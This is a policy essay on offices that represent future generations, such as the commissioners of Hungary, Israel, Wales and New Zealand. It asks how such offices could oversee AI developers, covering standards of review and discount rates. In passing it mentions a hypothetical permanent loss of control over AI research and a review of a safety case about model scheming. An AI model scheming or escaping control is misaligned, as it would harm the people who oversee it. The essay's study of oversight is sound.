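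Sudden catastrophes would also harm people alive today, so their self-interest largely protects future people too, which removes much of the case for a separate official. But it doesn't protect future people from a slow loss of control in which each year's step is harmless to the people alive that year. It also fails when living people take a risk and get most of the benefit. Suppose faster AI research would bring a cure ten years sooner, at a small risk of permanent disaster. A patient might reasonably accept that risk, and a regulator who answers to patients might accept it for them. People born in 2060 would have the cure either way, so they would face the risk for almost no benefit.

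### Speaking for people nobody can ask

Thompson is fairly sure that later generations won't want toxic chemicals and foul air, and that they will need some way of deciding together what to do about whatever they inherit. But he accepts that nobody can be confident they will want national parks, or even need renewable fuels. He would therefore give their representatives a narrow job as trustees of the democratic process. In the less demanding version of his principle, each generation should leave the next at least as much capacity for collective decisions as it has.

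An official who speaks for future people is fairly well suited to AI oversight. Nobody knows whether people in 2060 will want AI systems to run scientific research, and they may welcome it. The official could ask whether a developer's plan would leave them able to take the work back if they chose, without guessing what they would prefer.

González-Ricoy and Rey report that the political philosopher Anja Karnein, among others, finds appeals to future people's autonomy troublesome. Respecting someone's autonomy usually means deferring to their preferences, but here an official would substitute the official's own judgement. This problem is serious if the official claims to know which freedoms people will value, and smaller if the official asks whether a step is reversible. It remains even then, because someone has to decide that keeping a choice open is worth the money, for example the cost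 of employing researchers who stay competent at work that models do more cheaply.

Karnein also worries that speaking for future generations is a convenient way to pursue one's own agenda, since they cannot contradict anyone who claims to represent them. An official who disliked AI could oppose every new model in the name of people in 2060, and one who favored AI could approve every model on the same grounds. People can normally choose or remove their representatives, but future people can do neither.

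González-Ricoy and Rey collect three replies from recent political theory. According to the first, someone represents a group if the relevant audience, such as a court, accepts them in that role. This explains how the Filipino children could sue, but it offers little protection if the audience is easily fooled. González-Ricoy and Rey accept that the audience should have to follow some rules.

The second reply relies on shared interests or commitments. A gay legislator can speak for gay people in other districts who could not vote for that legislator, and perhaps someone today could similarly speak for people in another century. *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?* (2022) proposes communities that climate change has already harmed, because their experience is similar to that of future people and they are motivated to act for them. The equivalent group for AI is harder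 to identify.

The third comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit and works more like a jury. Jurors take no instructions from the public, but their decisions are meant to indicate what the public would decide if it heard the evidence. An office that works this way needs a narrow brief, independence from elected politicians and relevant expertise. The third is the most useful of the three because a legislature can write these requirements into a statute. González-Ricoy and Rey doubt that Israel's former commissioner met the standard, because the remit covered every policy area except defence and foreign affairs.

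Thompson concedes that none of this makes the official answerable to future people. He suggests making the official answerable to the requirements of the role instead, which he thinks can change how its occupant behaves. He also considers citizens' assemblies, such as the one in British Columbia, where ordinary people chosen more or less at random studied electoral reform for nine months. By Thompson's account, nearly all of them became remarkably competent in the technical details. A commission would have more expertise than an assembly but would be less similar to the people it represented.

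The official's weak accountability is a reason to limit their powers. In *Representing the Absent*, edited by Ruiz Fabri, Rosoux and Donati (2023), Rudolf Schuessler and Fritz Gillerke argue that future citizens should have a voice but no votes. Representatives with votes could help pass a law that burdens the living, knowing that future citizens could repeal it once they arrived. They would also have no direct interest in social justice today, so the poor would face opposition from both free-marketeers and advocates of the future. An official overseeing AI could similarly work against the poor by delaying a cheap medical tool that wealthy patients barely need.

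Ludvig Beckman, in the same volume, questions whether such an office could claim democratic legitimacy. He argues that being included in a democracy means having a say over its basic rules as well as its policies, and nobody can give that power to the unborn. Appointing proxies for them therefore doesn't make a system more democratic. He would base the case for the office on justice instead. If he is right, an official who faced a hostile developer could not claim a mandate from the people of 2060 and would have to rely on the quality of the argument.

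An ombudsman fits these limits well. Beckman and Uggla (2017), in *An Ombudsman for Future Generations, Legitimate and Effective?*, argue that an office unable to punish or compel is easier for parliaments to accept and easier to reconcile with democratic principles. Drawing on ombudsmen in other fields, they conclude that such offices can make a political difference in some cases. But acceptance doesn't guarantee that an office will last. Israel closed its commission after one term, and Hungary merged its commissioner into a broader office.

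One worry is that appointing an official to care about the future lets everyone else stop. Alemanno (2024), in *Protecting Future People's Future*, argues that new and scattered institutions are not enough and that all public authorities must take the future into account, although he still sees a role for dedicated bodies in holding them to it. One of Thompson's suggestions, which he calls speculative, would help. Under his "posterity impact statements", a government must justify any damage it does to the democratic capacities of later citizens and defend its reasons before an independent authority. If a developer had to write such a statement itself, instead of leaving the analysis to the official, its own managers would have to think about the future. The official would read the statement, ask for the evidence and publish the disagreements.

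### Experiments with imaginary future people

Economists have tested a small part of the fifth step in the laboratory. *Negotiating with the future* (Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which each group plays one generation in a sequence. A group can take a larger payment and leave the next group worse off, or accept less and pass on the same opportunities it had. In some groups, the researchers asked a participant to negotiate on behalf of an imaginary future generation. Of those groups, 60% accepted the smaller payment, compared with 28% of the others.

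That is a large effect for an instruction that changes nobody's payment. It supports Thompson's belief that a role can alter how people behave. But 40% still chose the selfish option when a spokesperson for the future was present.

The approach has since grown into a programme called Future Design, which Saijo's *Future Design for Sustainable Nature and Societies* (2022) presents as a way to build a society for future generations. *Reconciling intergenerational conflicts with imaginary future generations* (Hara, Yoshioka and colleagues, 2017) describes its use outside the laboratory, in a Japanese municipality where participants deliberated about real local questions. Researchers in the field report that groups speaking for the future produce more innovative plans. That is encouraging, but later residents won't necessarily be glad of an innovative plan, and nobody can check for decades whether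 they are.

*Designing research strategy and technology innovation for sustainability* (Hara, Miura and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to research strategy in metallurgy. Of these studies, it is the closest to a decision inside a technology company, but it is a single case study.

Another experiment gives less support to the case for an ombudsman. In *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014), groups of five shared a pool of 100 units, from which each player could take up to 20. The pool refilled for the next group if the current group took no more than 50 in total; otherwise, later groups got nothing. Groups almost always destroyed the resource when players decided individually, mainly because a minority took far more than their share. Groups consistently preserved it when players voted and everyone received the median amount proposed.

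No one in that game spoke for the future. Voting worked because most players were willing to be fair, and because a vote restrained the greedy minority and reassured those who would take less only if others did. It failed when it bound only some of the players. A handful of competing AI developers are much like the players who chose individually. An ombudsman has no power to bind them, and persuading four of five to slow down might achieve little if the fifth carried on.

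Laboratory experiments can show that people's concern for later generations isn't fixed and that the way a group makes its decision can matter a great deal, but not how large the effect would be in a company. The players knew exactly how their choice would affect the next group, whereas managers at an AI developer would disagree about whether there was any danger. Players gave up only a small payment and had no competitors or employer to worry about. They also had little time to tire of the exercise, while a manager who hears from the same official at every release may start to acknowledge the advice without acting on it.

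Kamijo and colleagues' negotiator also belonged to the group and took part in its decision, while an ombudsman usually writes a report afterwards. Their result is therefore better evidence for putting someone in the release meeting than for appointing an official outside the company. A developer could test this by adding a participant who speaks for people in 2060 to a random half of its internal reviews and comparing the decisions with those from the other half.

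## What commissioners for future generations have achieved

Officials who represent future generations have argued with finance ministries, property developers and, in Hungary, an army that wanted a radar station on a hill, whereas their counterparts in laboratory experiments argue with a few strangers for an afternoon. Four of these officials' offices have run for long enough, or ended clearly enough, to compare.

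Hungary, Israel and Wales each created a commissioner whose title mentions future generations. New Zealand has a Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment, but the law that created the post also asks people who manage natural resources to consider the needs of future generations. The UN has also presented Norway's ombudsperson for children as a pioneer, but Debisso and Szabó (2021), in *An Institution for a Sustainable Future*, regard the Welsh and New Zealand offices as much closer to the Hungarian model.

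| Office | Founding law | Main hold over decisions | Best-known case | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | Amendment to the Ombudsman Act, 2007 | Could challenge permits and ask courts to suspend harmful activities | Supreme Court annulled a licence for a military radar | Parliament turned it into a deputy's post in 2012 |
| Israel | Amendment to the Knesset Law, 2001 | Could ask for time to comment on bills | No single clear case | The Knesset let it lapse in 2006 |
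| Wales | Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 | Public bodies must follow a review's recommendations or justify doing otherwise | First Minister refused a new motorway | Still running |
| New Zealand | Environment Act 1986 | Can demand information and publish findings | Parliament passed a climate law in 2019 | Still running |

### Hungary's commissioner and how he used the courts

The Hungarian office began as a campaign by the environmental group Protect the Future. László Sólyom, the first president of Hungary's Constitutional Court, drafted a bill for the group in 2000. Parliament showed little interest, so the campaigners started a shadow ombudsman, which took up cases and published annual reports as if the bill had passed.

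According to Tóth Ambrusné (2010), in *The Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations of Hungary and his Impact*, one party refused to pay for another state institution, so the deal that created the commissioner abolished an existing deputy ombudsman's post to make room. The main opposition party liked the idea of an official with strong powers to investigate the government. Once all five parties had agreed, the campaigners immediately held a press conference so that nobody could quietly back out. They got about 85% of the powers they had originally asked for.

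Hungary's parliament passed the law creating a commissioner for future generations almost unanimously in late 2007. After three failed votes, it agreed on the lawyer Sándor Fülöp in May 2008. His term was six years, two years longer than the election cycle, and only a two-thirds majority could remove him.

Fülöp had powers that most ombudsmen lack. During an investigation, he and his staff could enter any premises and read any document without asking a court first. They could call on any person or organisation to stop harming the environment, and if the reply was unsatisfactory, they could ask a court to suspend the activity. They could also appeal against environmental permits, join other people's lawsuits, and seek to suspend an official decision that looked illegal and threatened irreversible damage.

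Hungary's other ombudsmen had weaker powers. The law's official justification for this difference was that late or unlawful decisions about the environment often cause irreparable damage. The same reasoning would apply to some decisions by AI developers.

The office had 35 staff, 19 of them lawyers. The others included two economists, two biologists, an engineer, a climate specialist and a doctor. Parliament gave it 266.8 million forints for 2009, a little under a million euros at the time, and slightly less for 2010.

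By the end of 2009, after about a year and a half, the office had received 422 complaints, opened 271 investigations and finished 97. It issued formal statements in 37 cases and found something wrong in 26. Tóth Ambrusné, who was a legal adviser there, attributes the backlog to having to train staff and create procedures while complaints were already arriving.

Most of those complaints had little to do with the distant future. The office's *Comprehensive Summary of the Report of the Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations* (2010) lists local planning as the main subject, followed by matters such as noise, smells, traffic and rubbish. In the village of Kissomlyó, the office rejected neighbours' complaint about the smell of a poultry farm on the grounds that people living near a traditional farm have to put up with more than people in a city.

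Part of the reason was that the law Parliament adopted mostly protected the environment of people already alive, whereas the campaigners had wanted a wide duty to future generations. Fülöp tried to make up for this with projects of his own. His staff calculated how much greenhouse gas Hungary could emit between 2000 and 2049, and he asked the political parties to promise an 80% cut by 2050 in their election campaigns. He also persuaded the state to keep funding its agricultural gene banks, which preserve crop varieties that farmers may need in a different climate. Still, his office spent much of its time on present-day problems because those were what people wrote to it about.

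### What changed because of him

The office's staff took part in 130 conferences in two years, and Tóth Ambrusné reports 353 press articles about the commissioner. She puts the combined reach of the printed and online coverage at 84 million readers, in a country of about ten million people. These figures measure how active the office was, but not whether it was effective.

The radar case is much better evidence. The army wanted to build its station on Tubes, a hill above the city of Pécs, inside the zone that protects the drinking water of about 160,000 people. Residents protested and went to court for years. The Budapest Metropolitan Court decided that a special military law relaxing the building rules also overrode the rules protecting water.

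Fülöp asked the Supreme Court for an extraordinary review of that judgment. The court accepted his claim and annulled the building licence. The army could have applied again, but the defence minister announced that it would not build on Tubes.

An official's influence is rarely this clear. A court had already ruled in the army's favour, the commissioner intervened with a specific legal argument, and a higher court reversed the ruling. The residents also deserve much of the credit because they had kept the dispute going, but without his request the earlier ruling would probably have stood.

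The Hungarian commissioner also lost a dispute over a company's plan to build a straw-fired power plant in Szerencs, a town in the buffer zone of the Tokaj wine region, a World Heritage site. He found that no authority had checked how the plant would affect the site, but the supervising authority rejected his recommendations and a court sided with the authority. However, his investigation also showed that Hungary had not properly applied the World Heritage Convention, and the culture ministry then invited his office to help draft a new law that would apply to similar projects.

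According to the Parliamentary Commissioner's summary, authorities accepted the office's arguments and changed their decisions in roughly half of the cases. This is the office's assessment of its own work, and the summary does not make clear which cases it counted. If it counted only the 26 in which the office had found something wrong, authorities changed about 13 decisions. That would be a respectable result for a new institution, though small compared with the 422 complaints.

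The office commented on dozens of legislative proposals. When the responsible ministry failed to send it a bill on forests, the commissioner took his objections to Parliament's environmental committee, and several members submitted amendments based on them. His objections to the 2010 state budget had no effect, despite a formal statement, a letter to the prime minister and a conference. The office was generally most effective on specific legal points and least effective when it wanted the government to spend money differently.

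Ministries also found it easy to avoid him. Some sent draft laws too late for him to comment usefully. The law required him to help prepare Hungary's positions in the European Union, but by 2010 he had not been able to do so because the government never gave him the documents. When an investigation threatened a large investment, the developer or the municipality usually began by disputing his authority to investigate.

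### A broader mandate with less power

Hungary's new constitution, the Fundamental Law, took effect on 1 January 2012 and replaced the separate ombudsmen with a single Commissioner for Fundamental Rights. The Commissioner has two deputies, one for national minorities and one for future generations. Fülöp resigned that year because of the change, according to *The Role of the Ombudsman*, an account by the merged office (AJBH) itself.

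The deputy's formal mandate is wider than Fülöp's was. The constitution tells the deputy to protect "the interests of future generations", which could include education, health care and public debt as well as rivers and forests. But the deputy can no longer open an investigation alone. He has to ask the Commissioner to open one or to challenge a law before the Constitutional Court.

Debisso and Szabó argue that the merger has brought considerable advantages. The deputy can still publish his own opinions. A Commissioner who refuses a request to investigate must explain why in the annual report to Parliament, and up to 2021 no Commissioner had refused one. Some problems also affect both living and future people. In 2013, for example, the town of Ózd closed public water taps because poor families were in debt, and the two officials issued a joint report defending access to water for both groups.

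Szabó held the deputy's post from 2012 to 2016, so he was not a neutral judge. The absence of refusals might mean that the two officials agreed about everything important, or that the deputy asked only for investigations he expected to get. In 2020 they published 13 joint reports, mainly on noise, waste, air quality and environmental damage, which suggests that the broader mandate had not changed the daily work much. The article concedes that acting on the full mandate would have to wait until the institution was more firmly established.

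The weaker office has still had some successes, most of them through the Constitutional Court. In 2017 the deputy told several parliamentary committees that a bill giving more weight to the economic use of forests was unconstitutional. Parliament passed it anyway. He then asked the Commissioner to challenge the law, and in 2020 the court struck down several parts of it. As with the radar, a decision was reversed after a specific objection, although this time it took three years.

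The deputy's part in the court's 2025 climate ruling is less clear. The court annulled a central clause of the climate protection act with effect from 30 June 2026, partly because it violated the principle of intergenerational justice, according to an English text of the ruling published by Avosetta, a network of environmental lawyers. The court had asked the deputy for his opinion during the case, but its summary, Alkotmánybíróság (2025), shows that it also asked the Hungarian Academy of Sciences and every national park directorate, and that several environmental groups sent submissions without being asked. In *A jövő nemzedékek szószólójának közleménye* (2025), a statement from his office, the current deputy, Gyula Bándi, welcomed attention to the court's view that the constitution's protection of natural resources must extend to the climate, an argument that he and many others had helped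 to make.

Parliament re-elected Bándi in December 2022 with 163 votes in favour (AJBH's announcement of his re-election), for a term that runs until December 2028. The institution around him may change before then, because in July 2026 Parliament adopted a constitutional amendment that prepares for an entirely new constitution (law firm CMS, *Hungary’s parliament passes amendment of the constitution*, 2026). The last new constitution ended the commissioner's independence, and the next one could restore it or reduce the office further.

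### Israel's power to ask for time

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created the Commission for Future Generations as part of the parliament in 2001 and appointed a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham, to run it. The commission's job was to read bills, and Shoham could tell parliamentary committees how he thought a bill would affect later generations. He could also ask ministries, other state bodies and government companies for information. The commission did not take complaints from the public or prosecute anyone.

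The law entitled the commissioner to a reasonable amount of time to prepare his opinions. Shoham and his colleague Nira Lamay later argued that this amounted to a power to delay. A committee could not vote while it waited for the commissioner's opinion. Late in the year, when legislation attached to the budget has to pass by a deadline, a delay of a few weeks can prevent a proposal from passing.

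The Israeli commission is harder to assess than Fülöp's office because it worked through advice. An adviser who persuades a committee to drop a clause before a vote leaves little evidence, and the committee might have dropped it anyway. The commission had nothing to show that was as easy to verify as an annulled building licence, so when Shoham's term ended in 2006, his supporters had few results they could prove to a sceptical legislator. The commission may still have achieved as much, since early, quiet advice may well work better than a lawsuit.

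The Knesset never appointed a successor and later repealed the provisions that had created the post. Accounts of the closure usually mention two reasons, the commission's cost and a feeling among members that they had given it too much authority to interfere with their work.

### Wales and the duty to explain

Section 20 of the 2015 Act gives the Welsh commissioner their most important formal power, which is to review how a public body takes account of the long-term effects of its actions and to make recommendations. The body must take all reasonable steps to follow them, unless it has a good reason not to or decides to deal with the problem in another way. It must also publish its response.

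A council that disagrees with the commissioner's recommendations can reject them, but it must publish its reasons. The commissioner has rarely used this power. Sophie Howe, who held the post from 2016 to 2023, reviewed how nine public bodies buy goods and services, and later how the Welsh Government was applying the Act.

People most often credit the office with stopping a new stretch of the M4 motorway around Newport, which the Welsh Government had planned for years at a cost of well over £1 billion. Howe opposed the road publicly, rather than through a review, and argued that it was incompatible with the Act. In June 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, refused to go ahead, although a planning inspector had recommended the road after a long public inquiry.

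Drakeford cited the cost and said he also attached more weight to the environmental damage than the inspector had. The second reason resembles Howe's argument, but environmental groups had been making the same argument for years, and a government short of money might have cancelled the road without hearing it. Howe got the result she wanted, which is weaker evidence of a commissioner's influence than the Hungarian cases, where the record shows a decision changing after a particular legal challenge.

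Wales has an unusual second check, because the Auditor General also examines whether public bodies follow the Act. In 2025 the Auditor General reported that the Act had changed how some of them work but had not produced the intended change across the whole system. A committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, opened an inquiry into the Act the same year.

The law requires the commissioner to publish a report every five years. The *Future Generations Report 2025* shows both the reach of the office and how easily the government can dismiss its advice. It included the recommendation for a commission on AI, which the Welsh Government marked "Not applicable". That response gives the commissioner very little evidence of whether anyone considered the argument.

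The Welsh office has probably had more influence on the routine work of public bodies than the offices in Hungary and Israel have. The Act requires public bodies to set objectives and report on them whether or not the commissioner is looking at them. This has little value unless it makes officials think further ahead, which is hard to judge from the documents because they would look much the same if officials wrote the required paragraphs and carried on as before.

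### Why New Zealand's office has lasted

New Zealand's commissioner's office opened in 1987 and has continued under many governments led by both main parties. The commissioner is an officer of Parliament, independent of the ministers whose work the office examines, and serves renewable five-year terms. The office, like the Welsh one, has a few dozen staff at most.

The commissioner cannot make binding rulings or reverse a public authority's decision, but has strong powers to gather evidence. The Environment Act lets the commissioner question people on oath and require any person to provide information or documents for an investigation. The commissioner also chooses what to investigate, so the office can spend a year on one large question instead of answering several hundred individual complaints.

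Jan Wright, who was commissioner from 2007 to 2017, used that freedom to investigate 1080, a poison that conservation workers drop from aircraft to kill possums, rats and stoats. Hunters and some animal-welfare campaigners wanted the government to ban it. In 2011 Wright concluded that the country would lose many of its native birds without 1080 and should use more of it. The government later paid for larger poison drops to protect the birds.

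Wright's report bears on Karnein's worry that officials who speak for the future will simply pursue their own agenda. It recommended dropping more poison into forests, which people might not expect from an environmental watchdog. One case can't show that the office is always so open-minded, but critics could check the report's evidence without guessing at Wright's motives.

In 2017 Wright recommended a climate law modelled on Britain's, with a long-term target, interim emissions budgets and an independent committee to advise on them. Parliament passed a law with all of these almost unanimously in 2019. But the youth organisation Generation Zero had already been campaigning for a similar law, and a new government had come to power promising one. Wright's report may have made the idea easier for the opposition to accept, which would be a contribution even if the law would have passed without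 it.

The office has probably lasted partly because it annoys different people at different times. Wright's successor, Simon Upton, had been environment minister in a centre-right government, so conservatives could hardly dismiss him as an activist. Parliament also benefits, because ordinary members have no ministry to do their research and can use the office's independent reports to question ministers.

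### Do strong offices die young?

The four cases appear to fit the common claim that legislatures abolish oversight bodies that can delay or block decisions and keep those that only give advice. Israel's commission could delay bills and lasted one term. Fülöp could take the state to court and lost his independence after less than four years. The Welsh and New Zealand commissioners mostly publish reports, and their offices still exist.

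Israel is the better evidence for the claim, because some of the people who let the office close reportedly complained about its power. But its power isn't the only explanation for the closure. The commission also cost money, and it had lost its patron. Yosef Lapid, the politician behind the original bill, belonged to Shinui, which had been one of the largest parties in the Knesset but lost all its seats in the 2006 election. An office with provable achievements and supporters in the new parliament might have survived the same complaints.

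In Hungary the claim looks weaker. The 2012 constitution reduced Fülöp's office, the strongest of the ombudsmen's, to a deputy's post, but it did the same to the commissioner for national minorities, who had never had his powers over permits and polluters. If power had been the main problem, Parliament could have removed those powers and left the other office alone. Fülöp had also lost an important ally when Sólyom's term as President of the Republic ended in 2010.

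The government may have disliked the environmental commissioner most and found a general merger the easiest way to deal with him. But the later history of the office also counts against the claim. The deputy has helped to overturn parts of an act of Parliament, and the deputy's post has now lasted about four times as long as the independent commissioner's did.

The New Zealand office raises a different difficulty, because an office can be strong in one way and not in another. Its commissioner can question people on oath but cannot stop a decision. The power to stop decisions may be what legislators object to. If so, an AI overseer could have extensive powers to see what a company is doing without attracting the hostility that ended the Israeli commission. This is a hopeful reading of one case, and the New Zealand office mostly examines public authorities, whereas a company might object to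 scrutiny at least as strongly as a government objects to delay.

The durability of the Welsh office hasn't been tested much yet, because the party that passed the Act led every Welsh government for the first decade of the commissioner's work. An office can look durable while its founders are in power, as Hungary's did in 2009.

Four cases that differ in so many ways can't establish that stronger offices close sooner. A better test would follow a few dozen ombudsmen and environmental commissioners over several decades, record their powers at the start, and compare how long they lasted, accounting for changes of government and constitution. Until someone does that, the claim is a reason to seek supporters for an office in several parties, but a poor reason to take away its powers in advance.

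### How far they reached into companies

For AI, a commissioner who can influence only governments would be of limited use, because companies make the decisions that matter most. The Israeli commission could question ministries, state bodies and government companies, but it had no authority over private firms, which would have come to its attention only through a bill. The Welsh commissioner's section 20 reviews also cover only public bodies.

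Hungary's original commissioner had much broader powers. His right to enter premises extended beyond government buildings, and private persons and organisations had to answer his statements by a deadline. In practice he often dealt with companies through the authorities responsible for supervising them. When two people in Mohács complained about noise from a fibreboard factory, his office found that the noise was excessive and that the environmental inspectorate had neither demanded a noise-reduction plan nor imposed a fine. After his statement, the authorities measured the noise and decided to act.

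That method requires an inspectorate with rules to enforce. Factory noise has legal limits, and the commissioner could embarrass an official who had ignored them into applying them. In the hypothetical case of the company that hands its research to its own models, there might be no legal limit and no inspectorate, so the commissioner would have had to confront the company directly. He would also have had to show that the plan harmed the environment, because his strongest powers covered only that kind of harm.

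Since 2012, Hungary has had a deputy commissioner whose constitutional duty to protect the interests of future generations is broad enough to include AI, but who cannot start an investigation without the Commissioner. The earlier official could enter companies, but had a mandate too narrow to ask about their AI models.

New Zealand's commissioner has the powers closest to those an AI overseer would need. The commissioner can demand information from any person, including a company, but only about the environment. If a developer built a data centre near Auckland, the commissioner could require its managers to produce their figures for electricity and cooling water, and question them on oath about how much they expected to use in 2040. It would be much harder to obtain the minutes of the meeting at which they decided to let their AI systems train the next generation of models, unless somebody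 could show that the decision was connected to the environment.

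## What question the body should be asked to answer

Suppose an official did obtain the minutes of that meeting, and they show that the invented company's managers discussed the long-term danger for twenty minutes, accepted a staff estimate that it was small, and approved the plan. The official would need to know whether to confirm that the discussion took place, check whether the estimate is sound, or judge whether anyone should tolerate a danger of that size. Each task applies a different standard of review, which is the test a reviewer uses to judge someone else's decision.

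| Standard | Question | What the body must prove | What the developer can contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | Did the developer consider the long term? | The record lacks a step that the law requires | Whether the law really requires that step |
| Reasoned | Does the evidence support the developer's conclusion? | The argument has a gap that matters to the result | Whether the gap is real, and whose assumptions are better |
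| Substantive | Is the risk acceptable? | The risk is above some limit | The estimate, the limit, and the official's right to set it |

### Did anyone consider it?

British ombudsmen mostly work to the procedural standard. The *Health Service Commissioners Act 1993* does not let the health ombudsman question "the merits of a decision taken without maladministration", which roughly means a decision that officials reached properly. According to the Legal Action Group's *The meaning of maladministration*, an ombudsman who finds nothing wrong with the handling must give no view on whether the decision was right. The Welsh duty to take account of long-term effects is close to this standard. A promise in Anthropic's earlier policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, was also close to it. The company said it would have a third party check about once a year whether it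 had kept its main procedural commitments.

A procedural finding is hard to dispute. If the law requires a written assessment of effects in 2060 and the company's file has none, the company's best defence is to argue that the law didn't require one in this case.

An American case shows how well that defence can work. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions. In 2025 the Supreme Court considered one such study, for an 88-mile railway in Utah. It ruled 8–0 that the agency did not have to consider upstream and downstream projects "separate in time or place" from the railway (SCOTUSblog, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*). The opinion, quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), calls the Act "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock". Agencies now get "substantial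 deference" on what their studies cover, although Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the Court clarified the old standard or announced a new one.

An AI developer could use the same argument. In the hypothetical case, the long-term danger comes from the successors that today's models will help build, and the company could call each successor a separate project. A duty to consider the long term would therefore have to mention those successors explicitly.

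Even a well-drafted duty can turn into box-ticking. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) uses the term "paper safety" for safety cases that are only bureaucratic exercises to rubber-stamp a conclusion. After two or three reports, a developer's lawyers would know which paragraph satisfies the commissioner and could paste it into the next file. The managers' discussion could shrink from twenty minutes to two without changing the commissioner's findings.

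### Does the evidence support the conclusion?

Some ombudsmen review substance as well as procedure. In *Complaint about Council's investigation into a councillor's alleged code of conduct breaches* (2019), the New Zealand Ombudsman described looking at both in a council's conduct, without generally replacing the council's judgement with the Ombudsman's own.

Canadian courts have worked out this middle position in detail. Under the Supreme Court's *Vavilov* decision, excerpted in caselaw.ninja's *Reasonableness Review*, an official's decision must rest on rational and logical reasoning and must fit the relevant facts and law. The reviewing court should not go on a "line-by-line treasure hunt for error". Daly's *One Year of Vavilov* explains that the court also may not supply better reasons to rescue a badly reasoned decision.

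METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, found the evidence inadequate and still agreed with the conclusion. A commissioner bound by that last Canadian rule would have sent the report back and asked for better reasons, even while believing that the risk was very low. This seems right for an overseer, because a company whose weak argument is accepted has little reason to improve it before the next model, when the conclusion might be wrong.

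The Canadian burden of proof would suit AI less well. According to the law firm Torkin Manes' *Tribunals and courts defining reasonableness*, whoever challenges a decision must prove it unreasonable. An AI developer holds nearly all the evidence, so under that rule a sparse record would protect the developer. A better mandate would let the commissioner report that a conclusion is unsupported whenever the developer cannot produce evidence for it.

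Outside reviewers have already applied something like the reasoned standard to Google DeepMind's argument that a model was incapable of scheming (pursuing hidden aims while deceiving the people in charge). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports "important gaps and shortcomings", though it attributes them more to the state of the field than to the company. It also warns that published criticism could discourage developers from sharing their safety cases, which is a good reason to make sharing compulsory.

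The weakness of this standard is that experts can dispute an argument almost indefinitely. Mondaq's *Don't just do it, justify it* describes the case of Ms Pepa, whose visa had expired before officials ordered her removal from Canada. An immigration tribunal held that she had therefore lost her right of appeal. Two lower courts found its decision reasonable, but the Supreme Court rejected it by seven votes to two. How far a model's aims might drift over ten successors would be much harder to settle than the question in that case, which was the date on which someone had to hold a visa. A developer with forty specialists could answer each criticism with a new simulation until the model was obsolete. The commissioner would need the power to end the exchange, perhaps by allowing the company one written reply and then publishing.

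### Is the risk acceptable?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outsiders check developers' practices against standards and verify their safety claims. These tasks roughly cover the procedural and reasoned questions, but judging whether the risk is acceptable requires a different kind of authority.

New Zealand's ombudsman may challenge decisions that are legal but wrong by other standards. Te Ara's *Ombudsmen and officers of Parliament*, from the country's official encyclopedia, gives the example of a naval officer killed by explosives during a 1955 exercise. The navy refused to compensate his widow, but the ombudsman found that it had let unqualified people do dangerous work, and she was eventually paid. Hardly anyone would defend the navy's conduct, so it mattered little that nobody had elected the ombudsman. In decisions about AI, a patient who wants a cure ten years sooner and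 a person born in 2060 could agree on all the facts and still want different outcomes.

The commissioner also has no common limit to apply. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved the question of how developers could apply criteria for acceptable risk consistently enough for outsiders to compare them. If the commissioner chose a limit alone, an unelected official would be deciding how much danger society should accept. A legislature could set the limit instead, as some have for nuclear waste, with explicit time periods. But someone would still have to estimate the risk, and that requires deciding how much a harm in the distant future counts today.

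### Discounting a distant harm

Economists usually make that decision with a discount rate, which works like compound interest in reverse:

present value = value of the harm ÷ (1 + r)^t

Here r is the yearly rate and t is the number of years until the harm occurs. At 1%, a harm valued at 100 that occurs in 50 years counts today as 100 ÷ 1.01^50, or 60.8.

| Yearly rate | Harm of 100 in 10 years | In 50 years | In 100 years |
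|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.5 | 60.8 | 37.0 |
| 3% | 74.4 | 22.8 | 5.2 |

Governments disagree about the discount rate and sometimes change it. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, the White House budget office lowered its default from 3% to 2% in 2023. *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* notes that the office restored the older guidance in February 2025. That reversal cut the present value of a harm valued at 100 and occurring a century from now from 13.8 to 5.2, although no one had learned anything new about the harm.

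In Britain, HM Treasury has used 3.5% for the first 30 years and lower rates after that, and since 2018 it has limited these calculations to 125 years. It commissioned an independent review, and Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, recommended starting at 3%. They began with a version of the Ramsey rule, a formula that adds up separate reasons for discounting:

r = 0.5% + (1.25 × 1.5%) − 0.5% = 1.875%

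The first 0.5% is pure time preference, which counts welfare for less simply because it comes later. The bracket covers growth in consumption. If people consume 1.5% more each year, an extra pound will matter less to them, and 1.25 measures how quickly its importance falls. The final subtraction allows for rare economic disasters. After comparing the result with bond yields, a survey and other countries' guidance, they rounded it up to 2%. They then added 1% because an average public project brings the most benefit when the economy is already doing well.

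Projects that protect society from disaster pay off when people most need help, so Freeman and Groom would give them a lower discount rate. Under their recommended schedules, a benefit of 100 in a century would count as about 7.8 today for an ordinary project and about 33.9 for "social insurance" such as pandemic preparation. A safeguard on automated AI research looks more like social insurance, so a developer that treated it as ordinary spending would cut the apparent value of that benefit by more than three-quarters.

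These economists recommend a separate analysis instead of a standard rate for the largest decisions, including those that might change the economy's growth rate. They prefer real-options methods, which put a value on being able to change course later, for extinction and other irreversible changes. Handing AI research to the models could speed up growth and might be impossible to undo, so even these economists would probably not rely on a standard rate to judge it.

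### The hidden choice that matters most

An invented case shows how much each assumption can matter. Suppose that handing over control of AI research would bring benefits worth 0.5 today, but that losing control of it for good, 50 years from now, would be a harm of 100. The staff put the chance of that harm at 1 in 100. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the harm has a present value of 60.8, so the expected harm is 0.01 × 60.8, or 0.61. That is more than the benefit, so on these assumptions the company should drop the plan.

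| Yearly rate | Chance of the harm | Last year counted | Expected harm today | Does the plan pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 100 | No limit | 0.61 | No |
| 3% | 1 in 100 | No limit | 0.23 | Yes |
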